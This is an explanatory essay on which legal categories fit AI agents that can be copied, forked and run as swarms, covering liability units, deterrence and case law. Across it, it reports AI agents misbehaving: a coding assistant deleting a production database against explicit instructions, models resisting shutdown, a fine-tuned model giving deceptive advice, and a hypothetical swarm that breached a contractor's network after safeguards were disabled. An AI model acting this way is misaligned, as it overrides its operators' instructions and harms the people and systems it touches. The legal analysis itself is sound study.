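# Which legal categories fit AI agents that can be copied and run in many instances

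## AI agents, copies and the basics of liability

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by choosing and taking its own steps, without a person approving each one. Agents answer customers, write and run software, buy things and move money. When an agent causes a loss, a court has to decide who bears it, and lawyers have searched older law for a category that fits. The candidates include the product or tool, the ship (which a creditor can name as the defendant), the deodand (in old English law, an object forfeited because it had caused a person's death), the slave of Roman law, and the company. All of these categories were developed for defendants and objects that a court can count. But an AI agent is software, so anyone who has its files can copy it, alter it and run it in thousands of places at once.

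### How an agent is built

An AI agent is built around a model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the connections between the network's nodes. The strengths of those connections, called weights, are stored as a file of numbers that determines how the model behaves. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but making an exact copy of the finished file costs very little.

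A bare model only turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, programmers add what Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, software that lets the model plan over many steps and connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The agent also needs instructions. When a user sets a task, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the model receives the user's request, a long set of standing instructions from the provider, stored memories, and directions for using its tools. The computing power usually comes from rented servers, and a single conversation may use chips in several data centres on different continents, so there is often no single machine that a bailiff could seize.

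The developer of an AI agent trains the underlying model, and the deployer puts the agent to work for its own purposes. They are often different companies, as when a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from an AI laboratory. Some developers keep the model's weights on servers they control and let deployers send requests over the internet, so they can retrain or withdraw the model for all their customers at once. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the built-in safeguards as relatively easy to remove. It places these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the problem extends to capable models.

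### Copies, forks and subagents

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and memory. Ten thousand instances can run on the same weights at once. One might draft contracts in England while another books freight in Brazil, without either having a record of the other's work.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish three ways to copy an agent: copying the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation up to that moment. Copying only the weights produces an agent with the same dispositions but no shared past. Copying the whole conversation produces an agent whose records of past dealings are identical to the original's. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists the question of which of the two is the original among the field's unsolved problems.

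Suppose an agent orders a hundred tonnes of steel and its operator then copies it, including its memory. Both copies now have a record of the order, but the seller agreed to only one sale. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes an engineering solution in which copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. Even if two copies give identical answers about who they are, only the one that the system's operators have authorised may continue as the successor. The other is a replica or a descendant, with whatever powers its own policy grants. The scheme works when operators follow it, but someone who copies an agent to escape a debt has no reason to do so.

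A fork is a copy that somebody then changes, by further training, new instructions or new memories, and that develops separately from the original. Forking is ordinary commercial practice. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2. The Decoder's first report, in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), described it as the second generation of Cursor's own model. Users then noticed references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and one of its vice presidents said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model came from that base. This was lawful, and Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Kimi's makers that Cursor used the model under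 an authorised commercial partnership. But outsiders learned of the model's origin from leftover references, and a maker that removed such traces more carefully might have kept a fork's origin hidden.

Behaviour can also pass from one model to another without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and that the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. The student may imitate the teacher's faults as well as its skills, but the two models share no weights that would prove one came from the other.

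A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The parent agent writes the instructions and may pick a different company's model, often a cheaper one. Arbel and colleagues cite Moonshot's announcement that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents on a complex task. Agents and subagents that work together on one task form a swarm. Most subagents stop running when their part is done, and unless someone has kept the logs, there is little record of what they did.

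In all these examples, a person or company decides to make the copy, or at least sets up the agent that makes it. That may change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports Anthropic's warning that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves.

Definitions of "AI agent" do not settle whether a group of agents counts as one agent or many. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to include an agent created by another agent, a copy that an agent made of itself, and a system of several agents acting together. This breadth suits the paper's purpose of leaving no agent outside the law, but it also means that a swarm of eighteen agents counts as both one agent and eighteen.

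### What liability is for

Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying money. It compensates the victim and deters harm, because people who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it. The deterrent effect grows with the likelihood of a successful claim and the size of the payment. Courts also aim to stop ongoing harm, which they can do by issuing an order (an injunction) or having officers seize the dangerous thing.

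A single remedy rarely both compensates the victim and prevents further harm. An insurer may pay a victim in full while the software that caused the loss keeps running unchanged, and a court may order a company to delete an agent without awarding the victim any money.

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. A grocer who leaves spilt oil on the floor all afternoon is negligent towards the customer who slips on it. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer cannot escape liability by saying that nobody can predict what an AI agent will do. In their view, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about, and after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer ought to know of the danger. They cite, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen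 left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy was burned in a freak explosion. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. The argument supports their own proposal for a registry of agents, but the rule on foreseeability is well established. The victim must still prove what reasonable care would have required and who failed to take it.

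Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. For example, a tiger's keeper is liable if it mauls someone, however good the cage was. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether a deployer should be strictly liable for an agent, or for a whole swarm that its agent directs. They warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if deployers had no practical means of managing and insuring the risk.

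A claimant also needs someone or something to sue. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued in its own name, such as a bakery company but not its delivery van. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) sets out the traditional scheme, in which everything is either a person or a thing. Persons include "natural" ones, meaning human beings, and "artificial" ones, such as companies and states. Being a legal person does not by itself make an entity answerable for what it does. An infant, for example, is a legal person who holds rights through others, but no court holds an infant responsible. Calling an AI agent a legal person would therefore leave open what it owes and what it could pay with.

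Legal claims are either in personam or in rem. An in personam claim is made against a person and is payable from all that person's assets. For example, a cyclist who wins damages from a careless driver can collect from the driver's savings as well as from the value of the car. An in rem claim is made against a thing, and the claimant collects from the thing or its sale price. When an American city forecloses on a house for unpaid property tax, it can proceed against the house itself, whoever owns it by then.

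Someone with a valid legal claim may still recover little money. The defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. An example is an uninsured driver with an empty bank account who seriously injures a stranger. A company can be judgment-proof even when its shareholders are rich, because limited liability means that owners lose no more than they put in. Someone who invests $10,000 in a café company that collapses owing $200,000 loses the $10,000 but keeps the family home.

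### Four test cases

The first case, the common model, starts with 10,000 identical instances of one model, run by many deployers for their own purposes. One instance, which a small firm uses to handle invoices, pays a forged bill and loses a client's money. The error looks the same from the outside whatever its cause. If the cause is in the weights, it is a common defect, meaning a fault present in every instance, and the other 9,999 would probably pay a similar forged bill. If the cause is in the firm's own instructions, or in something its instance had stored in memory, the other deployers have nothing to fix.

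In the fork case, an agent causes harm, and then somebody copies its weights, retrains the copy and runs it under another name. The new operator may be a stranger who downloaded a public file and has never heard of the victim. Or the old operator may have closed the business, and a friend may be running the copy. Retraining may have removed the fault, or it may have changed only the agent's tone and vocabulary.

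The swarm case follows a story by Arbel and colleagues set in 2030. A householder lets an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model, speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model, and sends out cheap agents on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the instance that approved the connection. In a second version, an unknown user set all this up to build a network of hijacked machines and tricked the Claude agent into taking part. The householder could not tell from the surviving records which version was true. The test case needs only that an agent starts subagents on several companies' models, that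 together they cause a loss, and that they are gone when the victim files the claim.

An ownerless agent is one that pays for its own servers and whose owner is dead or unknown. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sketches how such an agent could sustain itself. It would earn money online, for instance by designing posters, and use the money to rent cloud computing, where it would launch new instances of itself. Hobbyists already have some of the parts. Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, describes an open-source template called the Automaton that monitors the balance of its digital wallet and must earn enough to keep running. Somebody has to start such an agent, but it can keep earning money even if that person dies or is never identified. A claimant may then find that the agent's wallet holds money but that there is no defendant to sue for it.

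### What each legal category has to answer

When a dog bites a postman, the law treats that dog as the unit that caused the harm. Its owner is liable, in many places without proof of carelessness, and to the full extent of the owner's assets. Nobody can copy the dog, and destroying it under a court order ends the danger. Lawyers rarely need to spell out these answers for dogs, but all of them are unsettled for AI agents.

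A court could treat the weights, the instance, the swarm, or the legal person behind any of them as "the agent", and writers disagree over which of these it is. The choice affects how far a judgment reaches. In the common-model case, a judgment against one instance leaves untouched the 9,999 others that may have the same fault, while a judgment against the weights reaches deployers whose instances have harmed nobody.

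How much a victim recovers for a $1 million loss depends on whom or what the claim is against. An in personam claim against a deployer with $300,000 in assets recovers at most $300,000. An in rem claim against an asset that sells for $50,000 recovers $50,000, even if the asset's owner is a billionaire. If the operator is a limited company with $10,000 left, the victim gets $10,000 unless some rule lets the court reach the shareholders or another defendant.

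If an agent's liability stays with the original, an operator can copy the weights, abandon the old agent and carry on trading. But if liability follows every copy, a student who downloads a public model in good faith becomes liable for a stranger's debt. A rule between these two would have to specify how much retraining frees a copy from the original's liability. Composer 2 shows that this line would be hard to draw, because three quarters of its computing was used after it was forked from another model.

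A sanction may not stop the harm when an agent can be copied. Damages against one deployer do not change the model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can fix a common defect for all its customers, so an order against that developer may achieve more than any number of seizures. Once weights are published, the developer can no longer fix every copy. The subagents of a finished swarm can't be sanctioned, but the agent that started them can start the same swarm again. If a cloud company shuts down an ownerless agent, the harm stops only if no copy is already running on another company's servers.

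## What counts as one AI agent

Before a court can penalise "the agent" that caused a loss, it has to decide what counts as one agent. Human defendants can be told apart by their bodies, but there are at least seven ways to draw the boundary of an AI agent. Depending on which one the court uses, the same facts can involve one agent or a hundred thousand.

### Seven candidate units

"One AI agent" could mean a model's weights or, more narrowly, one running instance. It could also mean a conversation, which can outlast an instance because a provider may answer the first message from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, which re-reads the transcript first. Or it could mean a lasting set-up with memory and tools, which a firm would call "our invoicing agent" whichever instance is running. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) concentrate on this last kind of agent in *A Pragmatic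 View of AI Personhood*, because its persistence makes it plausible for people to have relationships with it.

Someone interested in a shared task would instead count the whole swarm working on it as one unit. The unit could also be a line of descent, which includes a model and all its forks and successors, or a registered account, which includes whatever acts under one entry in a record. Leibo and colleagues use "addressability" for what such an entry provides, a stable name that lets others find an agent and hold it to its obligations. The name could come from an official register or a cryptographic address.

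Different ways of counting agents give different totals once the test cases include specific numbers. In the common-model case, suppose 2,000 firms run five instances each. A firm's five instances share its stored memory but work on separate jobs, and each holds ten conversations a day. The firms buy access through forty software vendors, and only the vendors have accounts with the developer. In the fork case, a stranger retrains a copy of an agent and runs it on a rented server, with a fresh memory and a new account, while the original keeps running. The original and the copy each hold ten conversations a day. In the swarm case, there are eighteen Claude instances belonging to the householder, one instance of an OpenAI model belonging to an outside service, and fifteen Qwen agents running on the householder's own equipment.

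| Unit | Common model | Fork | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running instance | 10,000 | 2 | 34 |
| Conversation | 100,000 a day | 20 a day | 34 |
| Agent with its memory and tools | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Swarm | none | none | 1 |
| Line of descent | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Registered account | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these figures also depend on how we count subagents. The swarm contains two agents with memory and tools if subagents count as tools of the agent that started them, and thirty-four if each subagent counts as an agent in its own right.

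The unit counted as one agent determines which firms a suspension over the forged invoice would affect. Suspending the registered account would cut off fifty firms, only one of which paid the forged invoice. Suspending the agent with its memory and tools would stop five instances at one firm. In the fork case, the copy and the original are the same agent only if agents are defined by line of descent. That definition would also make Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 one agent, although different companies run them.

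Philosophers have compared several of these units while asking where a language model's mind would be if it had one, a debate Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review in *Where is the Mind?*. Their objections to particular units matter to lawyers too, because many concern whether a unit behaves consistently enough to be predictable. Hardware is a poor candidate, since one chip serves many conversations at once and one conversation moves between chips. The weights are little better, because the same model behaves very differently from one context to the next. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore picks a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation.

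Beckmann and Butlin prefer a slightly smaller unit, one model working on one conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each word, which only the same weights can use. In their example, Claude writes a line to rhyme with "grab it". The model selected "rabbit" before it began the line, and the stored results carried that plan forward. A different model that took over after the words "His hunger" would have those words but not the plan. A product that switches between a cheap model and an expensive one halfway through a task may therefore follow two plans in a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists from one step of the computation to the next. On his view, a court would have to deal with a new agent for every word.

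### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think lawyers need two kinds of identity for AI systems. A thin identity links an AI's act to the human or company responsible for it, much as a bank's "know your customer" checks link a payment to a person. A thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals that a court can penalize.

Their home-network story shows how hard it can be to establish even the thin link. The logs record that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection. That name identifies a product, but Arbel and colleagues think it would be naive to infer that Anthropic ordered the intrusion. The instance was apparently taking prompts from the household's Alexa device and from MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service. It may have existed only during the intrusion, or worked for MeshBoost for a long time.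 In the version with a malicious user, the user had disabled the safeguards on one OpenAI-based instance, which then started fifteen Qwen agents to set the trap. Thin identity would let investigators trace the agents to that user. But even where nobody meant harm, everyone who made or used one of the agents has a reason to keep the link faint, because they could be sued if the agent were traced to them.

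Suppose investigators do trace the agents, but find that the user has died or that every human involved took proper care. Thin identity is then no longer enough, because only the AI agents are left to penalise. Thick identity is needed to decide whether the eighteen Claude instances are one target or eighteen, and whether the Qwen agents belong with them. Arbel and colleagues judge this by behaviour alone. They count a collection of AI systems as one agent if it acts as though it were pursuing a coherent set of goals, whether or not any part of it is conscious.

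Legislators have not settled what counts as one agent either. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances or starts subagents.

### Six difficulties in finding an agent's goals

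Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to drawing boundaries around goals. The first is swarms. The seventeen copies have the same weights as their parent but different tasks, so nobody can easily tell whether they have seventeen sets of aims or one. Cooperation across models makes this even harder. The story involves products from at least four companies, and brand names are a poor guide to the underlying model. Amazon's Alexa, for example, runs on a custom version of Claude.

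An agent can be replaced gradually, like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. It may receive new weights in March, new instructions in May and a new memory store in July, and no single change marks the end of the old agent. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on the agent's goals. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model then gave violent advice, deceptive advice or anti-human opinions on half of the evaluation questions, while control models trained on secure code did so on none. A court that measured forks by the amount of retraining would have treated this model as nearly the same agent as before, even though its dispositions had changed broadly.

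Because agents can be created and destroyed quickly, one rule has to fit both a subagent that lasts twenty seconds and an agent that runs for years. Copying brings back the question of which copy is the original. The last obstacle is that researchers can't yet confidently read an agent's goals from its billions of weights, although anyone with the file can inspect them. Researchers have to infer the goals from conduct, even though two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

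### The argument for penalising AI agents themselves

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity despite these obstacles because of an argument about deterrence, which runs in four steps:

1. The people who make and use AI agents cannot monitor everything the agents do, at least at a price that leaves the agents worth using.
2. AI agents pursue goals and adapt to costs, so a penalty that raises the cost of a harmful course can steer them away from it.
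3. A penalty deters only if it frustrates the goals of the unit that chose the harmful act.
4. The boundaries of an agent in law therefore have to follow the boundaries of its goals.

They illustrate the third step with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. Suppose first that Betty cares nothing for Anna. Betty can steal, watch Anna be fined, and steal again the next day. Fining Anna more heavily or sending her on an ethics course won't deter Betty. To do that, a court has to tell the twins apart and punish Betty alone.

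Now suppose that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's thefts so that Betty can keep stealing, and will sign her savings over to Betty before the court can take them. Telling the twins apart doesn't help, because each will gladly suffer in the other's place, so a court has to treat them as a single agent and punish both.

Applied to software, the example implies that the right legal unit depends on the instances' goals. If each instance's only goal is to finish its own task, the law should treat each as a separate agent, because deleting one for what another did deters nothing. If their goal is for any copy to finish the task, the law should treat all the copies as one agent, because otherwise a court could delete the copy that did the harm and the rest could continue.

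Courts sometimes penalise two people without knowing which of them acted. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not distinguish between identical twins and neither would admit to being the father, so the court ordered both to pay child support. The same approach in the common-model case would make 2,000 firms pay for one firm's mistake.

The Brazilian order also shows a limit of the third step, which holds for deterrence but not for the other purposes of liability. A victim can collect from a fund whether or not losing the money frustrates anybody's goals, and switching off a dangerous agent stops it even if the agent doesn't care about being switched off. Even a penalty on the wrong instance may deter the people who run the agents. If a court shuts down the wrong one of a firm's five instances, the firm still loses business and has a reason to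 be more careful with all five.

### How far humans can control their agents

To support the first step, Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage in a legal system that can hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company could screen and supervise its staff, but it could not foresee every plan or watch every aisle. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the killings simply by not committing them. They argue that an AI agent's makers and users are in the company's position because the agent's goals emerge from training data, rewards, standing instructions, the user's request and the circumstances of the task, and no human fully controls that mixture. They cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.

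Opponents largely accept the point about monitoring. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees that a deployer could avoid harm by checking every output by hand, and that doing so would remove much of the reason for using the agent. Herbosch concludes that the law should give deployers the right incentives when they decide how much to rely on an agent, and developers the right incentives when they decide how well to build it.

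The comparison with Wal-Mart is also weaker than it looks, because the people behind an AI agent have more power over its conduct than an employer has over its staff. A developer can retrain a model, whereas an employer cannot rewrite an employee's character. A deployer can also change the agent's instructions or take away its access to the database. These controls are imperfect, as the deleted database shows.

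### Whether agents respond to penalties

The second step is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Arbel and colleagues reason that an agent that finds another route when a software tool fails will also find another route when the law penalizes one. They have built an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal rewards and penalties change. *Law in Silico* (2025) reports a similar result from a language model simulating life in several countries. Simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell when legal punishment was made to appear more severe. But the model was imitating human societies, so it may have been reproducing what its training text contains about people who fear punishment.

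Penalties imposed on the agents themselves have worked less well in experiments. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how much to put into a common pot. Letting human players punish one another raised their final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among AI players, the same change lowered contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The models included some with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the best agents.

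*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested sanctions in a simulated society of AI agents. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to commit crimes. Across the society, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The paper suggests that an agent acts from its prompt and assigned profile, so a sanction that changes neither may not change its conduct. Because one agent received nearly all the sanctions, the experiment is better evidence about Anchor's profile than about agents in general.

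Arbel and colleagues could reply that a penalty works only if it obstructs something the agent is trying to achieve, and that nothing in Anchor's profile made the sanctions an obstacle to its goals. But if the prompt determines whether a penalty matters to an agent, whoever writes the prompt determines whether the law can deter that agent.

An agent may also treat a penalty as a price. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections increased, because parents took the fine as the price of permission. An AI agent that sees damages the same way will cause harm whenever its task is worth more than the payment. Victims can accept that only if the payment covers their whole loss and somebody can pay it.

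### Which unit models treat as themselves

The fourth step requires goals with identifiable boundaries. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how firmly models hold to any such boundary. They trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to identify with the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then told every version that another deployment existed with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was "me".

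The original models called the copy "me" in fewer than 1% of their answers. The share was 70% among versions that identified with their weights, 80% among those that identified with the goal and 83% among those that identified with the preferences. It was 39% among versions that identified with the family, because in many answers they described both deployments as parts of one larger self. Versions that identified with the running instance never called the copy "me".

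The training also changed what the models would accept. Hao and Ho asked whether a maintainer should replace the current deployment with another that could do the work equally well. Versions that identified with their weights approved an identical replacement in 74% of answers and an unrelated one in 18%. Those that identified with the running instance approved in 11% and 5%. The versions trained to identify with their weights resemble the twins who do not mind which of them succeeds, and those trained to identify with the running instance resemble Betty when she cares nothing for Anna. A few hours' work with a public model may therefore be enough to change which kind of twin it resembles, and so the unit that a penalty would have to target.

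These were multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, from models that had no tools to act on their choices. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. Other work also finds that a model's sense of itself is easy to alter. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models accessed directly through a programming interface did not consistently identify with their own names, and telling them who they were led them to prefer themselves over rival models. In experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite, some models resisted shutdown more when their instructions described them as the only copy.

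A developer that misjudges what counts as one AI agent may make promises that have no effect. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because models might try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues observe that if a model's goals belong to a particular conversation, storing the weights gives it no reason to accept the end of that conversation.

This evidence makes the claim that penalties should follow goals hard to apply, though it does not refute it. A legislator cannot define in advance what counts as one agent if the next round of training can change it, and a court cannot easily establish it afterwards if the subagents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues accept that nobody can yet sort AI systems by inspection. They propose letting AIs sort themselves by giving them companies to run, called A-corps, because the AIs would want to share a company's assets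 only with systems that have the same goals.

### Whether only humans need incentives

Other lawyers see no need for thick identity. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) wrote that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems create benefits or cause injuries. Arbel and colleagues quote this as the leading statement of the opposing view, but they omit Balkin's qualification "at least at this early point in history". Balkin was describing the law's task in 2015 and did not rule out a different one later.

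Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people, so humans are "always the real parties in interest". Where a legal rule depends on intention, they propose that courts presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. This presumption prevents a company from escaping liability by giving a job to software, which has no intentions, instead of a human employee, who would have them. It puts no duty on the program itself. Their claim that AI agents lack human-like intentions is limited to those "we currently have".

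Herbosch also objects on practical grounds that, to make AI agents themselves liable for damage, legislators would have to define what each agent may legally do, give it an estate to pay from, and appoint humans to represent it. If an agent needs a human representative anyway, Herbosch finds it less appealing to make the agent a legal person. Arbel and colleagues reply that this picture of agents as limited already seems dated. They cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently about every four.

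In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies, yet they conclude that attributing an AI's conduct to humans achieves the practical results that others want from personhood. Greater ability alone therefore does not settle the dispute, which is about whether penalties on humans leave a gap that penalties on AI agents could fill.

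Arbel and colleagues point out that a responsible human may be abroad, dead, impossible to find or judgment-proof. This is a serious problem for victims, but a wallet that a court can seize would solve much of it without anyone having to discover the agent's goals. The problem is therefore a reason to give victims something to sue, which requires less than thick identity.

The other gap consists of harms that no human could reasonably have prevented, because only the agent had the relevant information when it acted. A penalty that the agent itself took into account would be useful here. But a deployer who must pay for every loss can give the agent the same incentive by instructing it to treat a stranger's loss as its own, or by choosing a model trained to do so. The results in *Guardrails Between Agents* suggest that such instructions may affect an agent's behavior more than a sanction after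 the event. Nobody has a reason to rewrite an ownerless agent's instructions, so any deterrent would have to work on the agent directly.

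## The law in force: a person or company answers for the agent

Current law does not treat an AI agent as a legal person, so victims sue the people and companies behind it, and courts do not yet have to identify the agent's goals. A victim can bring a product liability claim against whoever supplied a defective thing, or a negligence claim against anyone who was careless. Agency law makes one person answer for what another does on their behalf. Anyone who proposes a new legal category for AI agents has to show that it would work better than these older rules.

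### Product liability

Victims usually bring product liability claims against the developer. They have to prove that the defendant supplied a product in the course of business, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the harm.

American law recognises several kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, such as a mouse in one bottle of lemonade, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the factory was. A design defect lies in the plan itself. In many states the victim must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which comes close to proving negligence. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning.

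A fault in a model's weights is hard to class as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. Every instance matches the developer's file exactly, so none departs from the plan as a spoiled bottle does. But no engineer planned the fault either, since it emerged from training. Herbosch argues that courts should class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare victims from proving carelessness. This would help victims who can trace the agent's mistake to poor data. Courts would still apply the test for design defects to a fault that came from the standing instructions.

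American courts traditionally classed software as information or a service, so strict product liability did not apply to it. Gervais and Nay observe that courts increasingly analyse AI systems in terms of product design and foreseeable use. They cite *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal court in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages.

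The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and judges must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer that still controls updates can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if an update caused it or a missing safety update would have prevented it.

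In one respect, product law works well for a defect shared by every copy, because evidence from one victim's case helps the next and the developer is best able to correct the fault. But the Directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, excluding property and data used only for professional purposes. American strict product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss. The client who lost money to the forged invoice therefore has no product claim under either law, even if the fault is plainly in the weights, though a family whose photographs the same model deleted might have one in Europe.

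### Negligence

A negligence claim needs a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a foreseeable loss that the breach caused. It can be brought against both the developer, who may have released a model after skipping a safety test, and the deployer, who may have let an agent pay bills of any size without a second check. The deployer is often easier to sue, since it chose the agent's task and permissions. In the common-model case, the client would first sue the firm it had trusted with its money, and could probably sue in contract as well.

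Causation can be hard to prove when nobody knows why the model acted as it did. Herbosch compares this with medical malpractice, where a patient might have gotten worse even with proper treatment, and argues that courts can extend the solutions they already use in those cases. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people whom others expose to one, such as a patient who does not know the hospital uses it. The driver can decide how much to trust the system, but the patient can take no precautions.

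### Agency and vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The victim must prove that the employer controlled how the employee worked, that the employee committed a wrong, and that it happened within the scope of the job. A bakery is liable if its van driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but generally not if the driver had taken the van to the seaside without permission. For AI agents, this rule would make the deployer liable.

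Read literally, the rule does not cover software. An agent in the legal sense is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program also owes no duties, so it can't commit a wrong that someone else is liable for.

Contract law has already overcome a similar obstacle. Gervais and Nay point to American statutes that recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" without human review. The decision to use the system supplies the intention that a contract needs. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) wants the law to treat AI agents generally as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for errors in summaries that its human writers produce, so excusing it when software makes the errors would give it a reason to dismiss the writers.

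Whether a court treats the software as a tool or as something like an employee matters most when the deployer was careful. Suppose a firm tests its bookkeeping agent thoroughly and limits its permissions, but the agent still breaks into a supplier's computer to speed up a refund. If the agent is only a tool, the firm may owe nothing, because it took reasonable care. If the agent is like an employee, the firm pays unless the break-in fell outside the agent's job. The parties would then argue about whether the break-in was a bad way of doing the job or not part of the job at all.

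### How courts have ruled

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate fare information to a man booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. He won $650.88 in damages. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue statement through the chatbot, and the customer relied on it and lost money.

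Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Other courts need not follow the ruling, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. The ruling also depended on a finding of carelessness, so it doesn't establish that a deployer is liable for every mistake.

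In *Mobley v Workday*, the alleged agent is a software company. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment platform, and alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given it their task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated, but they show how agency law can apply to a developer whose software makes the same kind of decision for many deployers, without a separate lawsuit against each one.

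On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps, but none of the websites the summaries linked to made that connection. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000.

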